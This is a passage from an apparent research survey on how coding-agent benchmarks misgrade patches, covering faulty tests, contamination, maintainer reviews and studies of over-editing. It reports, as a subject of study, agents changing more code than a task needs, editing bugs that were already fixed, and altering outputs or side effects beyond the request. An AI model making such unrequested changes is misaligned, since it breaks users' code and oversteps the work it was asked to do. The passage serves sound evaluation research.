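In pylint-4551, for example, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers added in their pull request but which does not appear in the issue. A patch without a function of that name fails before any test can run, even if it reads type hints correctly.

The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4 percent.

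OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training (contamination). GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later Django release.

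### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how the company audited those tasks:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
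2. Agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the repository and the ability to run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent).
3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the reference patch before they saw the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements. They identified 249 broken tasks (34.1 percent).

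The audit sorts the faults into four categories, three of which lead to false rejections:

| Fault | What is wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the instructions leave out | False rejection |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to behavior that the tests contradict | False rejection |
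| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |

One task with misleading instructions involves writing out a table of contents as text. The instructions specify the output down to individual spaces, but the test expects one more space at the start:

```
Instructions:  " | Chapter 1 | 1"
Hidden test:   "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

An agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

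OpenAI's summary figure of about 30 percent broken tasks includes tasks whose tests are too weak, so it is not a false-rejection rate. For each of about 69 tasks (9.4 percent of the benchmark), the engineers' most common label was low coverage. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter cleared, so the audit provides little evidence about them.

The benchmark's later repair is firmer evidence that some rejected work was sound. In a task from the security scanner vuls, agents reported an application as `Sample.app`, while the test expected `Sample`. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that no agent had solved the task before engineers added the missing rule about the file extension to the instructions. The hidden test stayed the same, and all five systems shown for the repaired task solved it.

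### Why the same tests are too strict and too narrow

Developers usually write the tests in a pull request to confirm that their own fix works. They know the fix's function names and exact output, so they can test those directly, and they have little reason to test for mistakes that would appear only in someone else's fix.

Suppose the developers in the `page_count` example had put their rounding in a new function, `round_up`, and tested only that `round_up(10, 10)` equals 1. An agent that wrote the reference formula directly inside `page_count` would fail the test because `round_up` would not exist. An agent that happened to choose the same name but forgot the minimum of one page would pass, even though its patch would break the empty search.

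*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of test error in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. Models from two companies examined each fail-to-pass assertion. When an assertion looked too strict, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55 percent), the tests rejected an alternative that at least one of the models considered reasonable.

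To measure false acceptances, the researchers examined 1,854 accepted patches that a small model had written for tasks that survived this audit. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the old program and the reference patch but a different output on the agent's patch. Such a difference is a collateral regression under the three-program comparison. PatchDiff and the strengthened test suites lack this check against the old program. The researchers found regressions in 26.1 percent of the patches. For example, one patch to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored an option called `into`.

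That rate may not hold for stronger models, and some of the verdicts are doubtful. Two of the researchers independently rechecked 15 of the patches labelled incorrect, and one judged only 10 incorrect and the other 12. But the method also misses incomplete fixes and any regression for which the models could not write a working script.

### Loosening the tests and grading again

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tested whether loosening overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified would let correct patches pass. Two models read each task's issue and tests, and both flagged the fail-to-pass tests as too strict in 117 of the 500 tasks. In django-16667, for example, a date field crashes when someone enters a very large year. Resolving the issue only requires stopping the crash, but the test passes only if the result is exactly `"0-0-0"`.

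One of the two models then loosened the flagged requirements, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 1,331 (61 percent) now passed. That is an upper bound on the false rejections, because a looser test also lets more wrong patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 120 of 417 failed patches (29 percent) passed. Most of these 120 patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. The loosening step in SWE-ABS also risks accepting wrong patches.

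Pass-to-pass tests are probably fairer to agents, since an agent can run the old program to see the behavior it must keep. The regrading gives some support for this. On the flagged tasks, 90 percent of failing patches failed only fail-to-pass tests, compared with 51 percent on tasks that neither judge flagged. A study that counts only pass-to-pass failures should therefore be less affected by overly strict tests than one that counts every failure.

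### Scoring a test suite on many patches

A new test suite can reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones, and running it on the reference patch alone cannot check for both errors. *SWEPatchTest*, from October 2026, therefore supplies a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones for each of its 619 tasks. The researchers collected patches from many agents, reran the official tests, and labeled the patches that passed as correct and the rest as incorrect. After removing near-duplicates, they had 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches, or about 45 and 89 per task. Each agent under evaluation writes a test suite for the issue, and the benchmark runs it on the unpatched program, the reference patch and both pools.

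| Model writing the tests | Fails old program, passes reference | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column sets a severe standard. A suite that judged each patch correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all of a typical task's 133 patches right only 26 percent of the time. The acceptance rates are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected the most incorrect patches of the four, but accepted only half of the correct ones. (The other half includes some runs that crashed or timed out.)

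One of its suites, for the web server Caddy, had both errors. The issue was that Caddy would not start if a setting listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but the suite did not, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list.

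As the Caddy case suggests, the official tests may be too strict or too weak. The researchers removed tasks with visibly poor tests, but a patch that causes a regression still counts as correct if the remaining tests miss it. A test suite that catches the regression then loses credit for rejecting the patch. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with the official tests, and it can penalize the tests that a study of collateral regressions needs.

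### How the two errors change a measured rate

Suppose 1,000 accepted patches include 70 with a regression, so the true rate is 7 percent. A check catches 70 percent of the regressions, which is 49 patches. The measured rate then depends mostly on how many of the 930 sound patches the check wrongly flags:

| Sound patches wrongly flagged | Regressions caught | Total flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
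| None | 49 | 49 | 4.9% |
| 2% (19 patches) | 49 | 68 | 6.8% |
| 10% (93 patches) | 49 | 142 | 14.2% |

If the tests wrongly flag 2 percent of sound patches, these false flags nearly offset the regressions the tests miss. The measured regression rate is then almost right, although more than a quarter of the flagged patches are sound. If the tests wrongly flag 10 percent, the measured rate is double the true rate.

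The errors also make improvement look smaller. If a better agent halved the true rate to 3.5 percent, the rate measured by the check with 10 percent false rejections would fall only from 14.2 to 12.1 percent. An agent could also look worse than another with the same true rate because its correct patches look less like the reference and the check rejects more of them.

If r is the true rate, a the share of regressions that the check misses, and b the share of sound patches that it flags, then:

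- measured rate = (1 − a) × r + b × (1 − r)
- r = (measured rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

The second line is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to verdicts from language models. In the last row of the table, it gives (0.142 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.07, the true rate. But if a researcher believed that b was 12 percent instead of 10, the estimate would fall to 3.8 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − a − b is small, which happens when a check makes many errors of either kind.

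The tests in SWE-ABS rejected 19.8 percent of previously accepted patches. The true share of wrong patches depends on how often those tests reject correct patches and how often they miss wrong ones, and no one has measured either rate. If they caught every wrong patch but also rejected 10 percent of correct ones, the same formula would give a true share of 10.9 percent.

Applying error rates measured on one set of patches to another is risky. Wu and colleagues describe PATCH-SIM, an older filter based on the assumption that a good repair barely changes test runs that already passed. PATCH-SIM rejected none of 29 correct patches from repair tools, but 16 of 194 patches by human developers.

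### Five kinds of evidence about a patch

Because a single error rate leaves so much open, Wu and colleagues propose that studies record five kinds of evidence for each verdict on a patch. Their framework came out of an audit of 33 studies. PatchDiff shows what each kind covers:

| Evidence | What to record | In PatchDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where the tests came from and what the agent saw of them | A model wrote them after the agents had finished |
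| Behavioral scope | Which behavior the tests exercise | Functions that the developers' tests already call |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from, and whether that source could share the patch's mistakes | The reference patch |
| Execution integrity | Whether the tests ran properly and gave stable results | 20 runs per patch, with stable results required only on the passing side |
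| Label adjudication | How someone decided that a difference was a mistake | People judged 77 patches and left 51 undecided |

The framework gives no total score because strong evidence of one kind does not automatically make up for weak evidence of another. For example, running a test 100 times can show that its result is stable, but not that its expected value is right.

Wu and colleagues also ask researchers to report the share of wrong patches caught separately from the share of correct patches kept. The need for separate figures is clear from a study of ten repair tools, where PATCH-SIM reduced the number of cases in which a tool's top-ranked patch was correct from 176 to 127. Wu and colleagues also want uncertain cases kept in their own category, but they have not yet tested whether different people would fill in the five categories the same way.

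## Reverting each edit to find changes the task did not need

In 8 of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged incorrect, the error came from a change with no counterpart in the reference patch. Over-editing means changing more than a task requires. In a November 2026 study at Microsoft, Goel and colleagues measured it by reverting each edit in an accepted patch and rerunning the tests.

### From an agent's session to a verdict on each block

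The method works through these steps:

1. Replay the agent's file edits on the original repository, recording which step last changed each line. Discard the session if the result does not match the submitted patch exactly.
2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and changes separated by a single unchanged line belong to the same block. A new or deleted file is one block.
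3. Trace each block to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines. Simple rules and a language model label the purpose of that step, such as debugging, fixing or revising.
4. Revert one block, leave the others in place, and rerun the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.
5. Call the block needed if a test now fails and unneeded if they all still pass. If the reverted code does not parse, call the block needed.

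The score for a patch is its necessity precision:

- necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

In the paper's example, `parse_date("")` raises an error and should return `None` instead. An agent's patch has four blocks:

| Block | Purpose of the step | Tests without the block | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the type of the input | Debugging | Pass | Unneeded |
| Return `None` for empty text | Fixing | Fail | Needed |
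| Rename a local variable | Revising | Pass | Unneeded |
| Write a message to the log | Debugging | Pass | Unneeded |

The patch's necessity precision is 1/4, or 0.25.

Reverting blocks one at a time can make needed blocks look unneeded and unneeded blocks look needed. If two blocks contain the same safety check, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unneeded even if the program needs one of them. If one block defines a useless function and another calls it, removing only the definition causes a crash, so the definition looks needed.

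### Running the same calls on three versions

An unneeded block may still change what the program does, because the tests do not cover everything. To check for such changes, Goel and colleagues had a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write short scripts called behavioral probes. They gave the model the issue and the effect of reverting the block, but not the task's tests or the reference patch. Each probe calls the changed code and prints the results under the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the reference patch.

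Suppose the type check in the example makes `parse_date(5)` return `None`. Without the check, the function raises an error, as it does under the reference patch. The check therefore changes behavior in a way the developers did not. Renaming the variable would not change the result of any probe.

This resembles the three-program comparison, with the reverted version in place of the old program. It can trace a difference to a particular block, which PatchDiff cannot do. But the reverted version still contains the rest of the agent's patch, so its behavior may differ from the old program's. The study does not run the probes on the old program, so it cannot confirm that a block causes a collateral regression.

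### Larger patches, but not more code

The study covers the 18 models' 6,728 accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, plus 932 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model's patches contain 2.33 times as many changed lines as the developers' patches. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) reports a similar figure, about 2.2 times, for the median of 28 repair systems. Both ratios exaggerate the difference because they count the agents' tests, while the reference patches leave out the developers' tests. Outside test files, the median model in the Microsoft study changes 1.09 times as many lines as the developers, and in code blocks alone, 0.86 times as many.

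Goel and colleagues count unneeded blocks and all test edits as "extra edits". On SWE-bench Verified, 61 percent of these are tests, 21 percent code, 13 percent documentation, and 5 percent comments or formatting. Many reviewers would welcome the tests. On DeepSWE, where most tasks are feature requests, 58 percent of the extra edits are code.

The main comparison uses only code blocks, because agents' test edits don't affect the grading. Average necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified is 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers, so about 11 percent of the code blocks in an average agent patch are unneeded. On DeepSWE, agents average 0.797 and developers 0.785.

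The 11 percent figure is an average over patches, and more than half of the patches have only one code block. Such a patch scores 1 by definition, because reverting its only block would undo the whole code change. When all blocks are pooled instead, 26 percent of the agents' blocks are unneeded (3,987 of about 15,200), compared with 33 percent of the developers' (434 of 1,317). Agents do slightly better on both measures, but their 11 percent per-patch average is not comparable with the developers' 33 percent pooled share.

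On SWE-bench Verified, the amount of unneeded code a model leaves has no clear link to how many tasks it resolves. The rank correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision is −0.10. Claude Sonnet 5 resolves 80.6 percent of the tasks and leaves 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash resolves 81.4 percent and leaves 1.23. On DeepSWE the correlation is −0.59, so the models that resolve more tasks tend to leave more unneeded code.

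### Is the unneeded code damage?

Goel and colleagues probed 3,559 of the agents' unneeded code blocks, and 89 percent changed behavior. A reader could take this to mean that about a tenth of the code in an average patch does collateral damage. The reference patch's results on the same probes rule that out:

| Reference patch behaves like | Blocks | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The full agent patch | 1,263 (35.5%) | The developers made the same change, but no test checks it |
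| The agent patch without the block | 1,586 (44.6%) | The developers did not make this change |
| Each version on some probes | 133 (3.7%) | Unclear |
| Neither version | 169 (4.7%) | The developers changed something else, or the agent's other edits had an effect |
| Both, as no probe shows a difference | 408 (11.5%) | The block may have no effect |

More than a third of the probed blocks do something the developers also did. Removing them could leave the fix incomplete.

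The 1,586 blocks in the second row, about 10 percent of all the agents' code blocks, are the most likely places to find collateral regressions. However, some of them are probably useful hardening, meaning changes that help code handle unusual input. In the `parse_date` example, returning `None` for a number might prevent a crash for one user but hide a mistake made by another. The change is a regression if callers relied on the error, but the probe result alone cannot show whether they did.

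Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, give some idea of how common such hardening is. They inserted one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair, and then asked models to fix the functions. Among 530 passing repairs with especially large unnecessary edits, 64.2 percent added broad checks or fallbacks, and 34.7 percent changed the function's outputs, its side effects or the data passed to it. Some repairs did both. The changes to outputs, side effects or data are closer to damage because the original function was correct.

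Developers also write code that the tests do not need. Goel and colleagues probed 432 blocks of such code, and 363 (84 percent) changed behavior. Some of this code is presumably worth having, like the precaution in django-10973 that converts a database password to text.

### A stronger check that favors the developers

Goel and colleagues used the probes to build a stronger check. It also counts a block as needed if the reference patch behaves like the full patch rather than the patch without the block. They also tried counting every block that changes behavior as needed. The comparison depends on the rule:

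| A block counts as needed if | Unneeded in an average agent patch | Unneeded in an average developer patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting it fails a test | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| It fails a test or makes the developers' change | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| It fails a test or makes any change in behavior | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Under the stronger check, agents go from 2.3 points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. But the middle rule treats the two groups differently. For a developer patch, the full patch and the reference patch are the same program, so any block that changes behavior counts as making the developers' change. An agent's block counts only if it matches what the developers did. Under the last rule, which treats both groups alike, agents are 0.8 points ahead.

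The 4.5-point deficit is therefore evidence that agents make changes the developers did not make, but not that agents are more careless. The developers' apparent improvement from 33 percent unneeded edits to 3 percent also compares a pooled share with an average over patches. When both figures are pooled, the developers' share falls from 33 to about 5 percent, and the agents' share falls from 26 to 18 percent.

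The results also depend on which model writes the probes. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both probed the same 388 blocks, and found behavior changes in 89 percent and 81 percent of them, respectively.

Goel and colleagues have no human labels for the blocks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches, but they judged whole patches. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to labeling individual edits by counting the agent-written functions that people deleted before merging a pull request. People deleted 323 of 12,343 functions (2.6 percent), and the rate was 9.9 percent in pull requests that someone revised. These rates are weak evidence of how many unneeded edits remained inside the functions that stayed, and developers also delete functions for other reasons, such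 as a change of plan.

### Damage that reverting cannot find

The method checks only unneeded blocks for regressions, so it misses those caused by needed blocks. Patch A in the `page_count` example changes one line. Reverting that line brings back the empty second page and makes a test fail, so the patch has a perfect necessity precision of 1 even though it breaks the empty search. In 11 of the 22 incorrect patches in PatchDiff's sample, the fix itself caused the regression.

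There is also no block to revert when the agent has left out a necessary change. In django-11276, for example, Trae broke links because it changed `escape()` without updating `urlize()`.

The method also examines code outside the functions that the developers changed, which SWE-ABS and PROBE mostly ignore. Of the 14,591 code blocks that Goel and colleagues compared with the reference patches, 2,607 (18 percent) were outside those functions.

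Another way to isolate unnecessary edits is to give agents a bug that someone has already fixed. Any change to the program's code is then unnecessary, so no one has to judge each block. AI Council's *How Action Bias Breaks Autonomous Software Maintenance* reports that on FixedBench, a benchmark of this kind, leading models still edited the correct code in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

### Where the unneeded code comes from

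Goel and colleagues traced 83 percent of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks to steps that wrote the fix, 11 percent to steps that revised it, and only 4 percent (154 blocks) to debugging steps. An agent that cleaned up its leftover debugging code before submitting would therefore remove few of these blocks.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis et al., 2026) instead attributes unneeded changes to leftovers from the agent's search for a solution. In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines over three attempts, but only three lines from the last attempt were necessary. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Goel and colleagues label a step as fixing if the agent presents the edit as part of its solution, and code from an earlier failed attempt could get that label. The agents also differ. Scratch scripts rarely remain in the Copilot patches, but they account for half of the lines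 that TRIM removed from SWE-agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### Removing it without breaking the fix

Outside a benchmark, there are no hidden tests to show which blocks are needed, so Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a finished patch without them. Pruning reverts code blocks one after another and keeps each removal if the agent's own tests and the existing pass-to-pass tests still pass. It never removes the last code block. In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a closely related one, must justify every edit and drop those it cannot. The stronger check then determines whether each removed block was needed.

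| | Pruning | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 2,495 | 6,345 |
| Code blocks removed | 863 of 5,060 | 1,238 of 13,729 |
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded (precision) | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| Share of unneeded blocks removed (recall) | 67.3% | 35.5% |
| Regraded patches that still resolve the task | 89.1% | 98.2% |

Pruning removed about 460 needed blocks and 400 unneeded ones. Average necessity precision still rose from 0.936 to 0.975, because the measure covers only the blocks that remain and does not penalize the loss of needed code.

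The 89.1 percent figure also makes pruning look safer than it is. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had a single code block, so pruning could not change their code. The roughly 270 patches that stopped resolving their tasks all came from the other 1,027, a failure rate of about 26 percent. More patches may have lost behavior that the benchmark does not test.

TRIM also removes edits while the agent's own tests keep passing, but it starts with whole repair attempts, then moves on to files and single edits. On SWE-bench Verified, it removed 20 percent of the changed lines in existing files, and 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden tests. TRIM left 237 of the 330 patches unchanged, so the three failures amount to about 3 percent of the 93 it shortened. This rate can't be compared fairly with the 26 percent for pruning, because Mathai and colleagues ran only the fail-to-pass tests on TRIM's patches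 and could have missed regressions caused by removing edits that protected existing behavior.

In experiments on Linux kernel bugs, asking an agent to shorten a patch worked less well than using TRIM. TRIM removed 18 to 33 percent of the changed lines, depending on which agent wrote the patch, while agents given the best instructions removed 10 to 13 percent. Depending on the setup, 4 to 45 percent of the agents' revised patches were unusable, for example because the bug came back or the patch grew.

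Preventing the extra edits may be better than reverting them. When Zhu and colleagues told models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess edit size, measured as a share of the function's code, fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that repair systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small wrote patches about as large as systems without that instruction, but the systems also differed in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues compared the same models with and without the instruction. The functions in their study averaged only about ten lines, so the benefit may be smaller in a full repository. Neither study measured whether smaller patches caused fewer regressions.

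## Maintainers reviewing patches that passed

Running code can show that a patch changes untested behavior, but someone must decide whether the change does harm. Maintainers are well placed to decide because they know what their users rely on and already make this judgment for every pull request. In March 2026, the research organization METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests and gave a reason for each rejection.

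### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from pytest. Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, and the study put them through these steps:

1. Take the patches that passed the benchmark's tests and delete any leftover debugging files.
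2. Add the developers' own merged patches for about half of the tasks, chosen at random (47 in all).
3. Upload each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the repository in its historical state, without naming the source.
4. Have one maintainer review it on GitHub and either accept it or request changes. A maintainer who requests changes also picks a reason.
5. Count every agent patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

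The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 passing patches, and the other 31 were apparently failed patches reviewed to check step 5. Among these, the maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19 percent, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which found faulty tests in at least 16 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

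### Dividing by the human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches (32 of 47), although the projects had merged all of them. METR treats 68 percent as the score of a perfect agent and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

- adjusted rate = share accepted / 0.68

A model whose patches resolve 34 percent of tasks to the maintainers' satisfaction therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent. Benchmark scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests. METR reports an average gap between the benchmark and the maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

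| Share of tasks, average of five models | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Patch passes and a maintainer accepts it | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

Based on these averages, maintainers would reject about 42 percent of the passing patches after the adjustment, a little below the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

The adjustment is inexact, partly because its baseline comes from 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR leaves this error out of its confidence intervals. A raw rate of 34 percent would become 62 percent with a baseline of 55 percent, and 42 percent with a baseline of 81 percent. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the Rogan–Gladen formula would put the share of sound patches among those that passed at about 51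 percent instead of 58.

Some of the 15 rejected human patches may have real faults that the original reviewers missed. METR, however, attributes the rejections partly to taste, since maintainers rated the average human patch as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable.

Because only one person reviewed each patch, the study cannot measure how often maintainers agree. The adjusted gap is 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the large gap for pytest could mean that agents do badly on it or that its reviewer was strict.

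The evidence on trends is weak. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the 5 percent level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the field at their release. In scikit-learn, adjusted acceptance rates rose faster than benchmark scores. *Are LLMs not getting better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that acceptance rates took one step up in late 2024 and then stayed flat. A step fits the data slightly better than a slope (a squared error of 0.0117 against 0.0129), but five models are too few to determine which is right.

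### Reasons for rejection

The review form offered maintainers three reasons:

| Reason | Meaning on the form |
|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't correctly resolve the issue, or it has bugs |
| Breaks other code | The patch touches unrelated code and causes breakages |
| Code quality | The code is wordy, ignores the project's standards, or similar |

METR charts the main reason for each model's rejections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its passing patches over core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

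METR's commentary on the chart does not discuss the share of patches that broke other code. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, reads the chart as showing that maintainers rarely gave breaking other code as a reason for rejection. By contrast, The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors.

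Collateral regressions may not be rare even if the category is small. The form's definition covers only patches that touch unrelated code, but half of the incorrect patches in PatchDiff's sample contained a regression caused by the fix itself. A reviewer who noticed that Patch A in the `page_count` example breaks the empty search would probably choose "core functionality", because the patch has a bug. So some of METR's core-functionality rejections are probably collateral regressions, but the published categories don't show how many.

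Counting only one main reason per rejection hides some regressions. If a patch leaves the issue unsolved and also breaks something else, the chart shows only one of these faults.

The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the service that runs a project's tests and style checks on every pull request, because METR could not keep it working for old versions of the repositories. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8 percent of accepted patches failed the full developer suite. At that rate, about 20 of METR's 265 passing patches would have shown a failed test during an ordinary review. METR instead told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests, which may have made the maintainers less likely to look for breakage.

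METR doesn't report running any code to confirm the breakages that maintainers described, so a reviewer may also have rejected a patch for damage it would not have caused.

Other research offers only a loose comparison. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) puts 10.5 percent of rejections in a category that combines new defects with breaks in backward compatibility. Most of the rejections came without feedback or after inactivity, so the category must account for more than twice that share of the explained rejections. However, the pull requests had not necessarily passed any tests.

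METR does not conclude that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after a reviewer objects. Better instructions might also fix many of the code-quality problems. The study tested only one agent setup, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rates may not apply to the much stronger agents in use at the end of 2026.

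### Earlier audits had no category for regressions

In August 2025, METR published a smaller audit of harder tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from the stdlib-js and Hypothesis projects that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the tests from the developers' pull requests in 38 percent of its runs (±19 points). METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

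Only 4 of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four had too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, two had other quality problems, and one lacked part of the core functionality. The reviewers estimated that fixing the four would take 26 minutes on average. Their form had no category for broken existing code, and in some tasks there was little existing code that a patch could break. For example, one task was to add a new function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji, so no existing code depended on it.

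In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared passing patches with valid ones on 178 bugs in Google's internal code. Their agent, Passerine, ran Gemini 1.5 Pro and made 20 attempts at each bug. They called a patch plausible if it passed the tests that reproduced the bug, and valid if they judged it equivalent in meaning to the developers' fix. One researcher examined each patch and consulted two others on complex cases.

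| Source of the bug report | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With a valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers, which detect errors such as bad memory access | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) |
| A tool that finds tests that fail in certain orders | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) |
| People | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) |

The gap is widest for test-order bugs because the check runs the tests only in the order that originally failed, so a patch can pass and still fail in another order. Among human-reported bugs, 6 of the 20 with a plausible patch (30 percent) had no valid one. Rondon and colleagues call the gap for these bugs small, which it is in percentage points.

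These figures count bugs with at least one such patch in 20 attempts, so they don't give the share of passing patches that were wrong. They also don't separate regressions from incomplete fixes. Google's continuous integration would run many more tests on a patch before release, but Rondon and colleagues left it out of the evaluation.

The oldest of these audits, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), examined 251 patches that SWE-agent had written with GPT-4 and that had passed all their tests in the full SWE-bench. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch and settled disagreements by discussion.

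| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave the solution away | 82 |
| Incorrect | 32 |
| Incomplete | 37 |
| Changes different files or functions from the reference patch | 9 |
| Correct, but different from the reference patch | 76 |
| Correct, and more comprehensive than the reference patch | 15 |

The paper attributes the 78 patches (31 percent) in the incorrect, incomplete and different-location rows to weak tests. Its best-known result is a fall in the agent's score from 12.47 to 3.97 percent. That fall is larger than these patches alone would cause because the lower score also excludes the leaked solutions and 35 patches whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed.

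The categories describe how a patch compares with the developers' fix, and patches in almost any category could contain a regression. A patch that edits a different file may be a sound alternative, or it may break something the developers didn't change. The audit counts the 15 "more comprehensive" patches as correct because they handle additional cases, but handling them can also change behavior that the developers left alone.

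### What reading finds and what running finds

A reviewer can notice that a test is unfair or that an important input has no test. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 90 Django patches, of which SWE-ABS's strengthened tests had marked 60 as wrong and 30 as correct. Language-model agents applied a set of rules, the three authors split the checking among themselves, and the first author made the final decisions.

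Eight of the 60 patches that SWE-ABS judged wrong turned out to be correct. In seven cases, the failing test required a detail that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test was broken. Three of the 30 patches it judged correct were wrong, because each failed on an input that the reference patch handles and no test uses. These counts roughly indicate how often each verdict is mistaken, though only for Django.

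Reviewers can also anticipate damage to code outside the repository, which the repository's own tests cannot run. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a pull request that added the requested behavior by changing a public interface. The reviewer objected that this would break existing uses of it and recommended adding a new parameter instead. The benchmark turns such objections into tests and runs them separately from the tests of the requested behavior. Many agent patches passed the tests of the requested behavior but failed the ones based on reviewers' objections.

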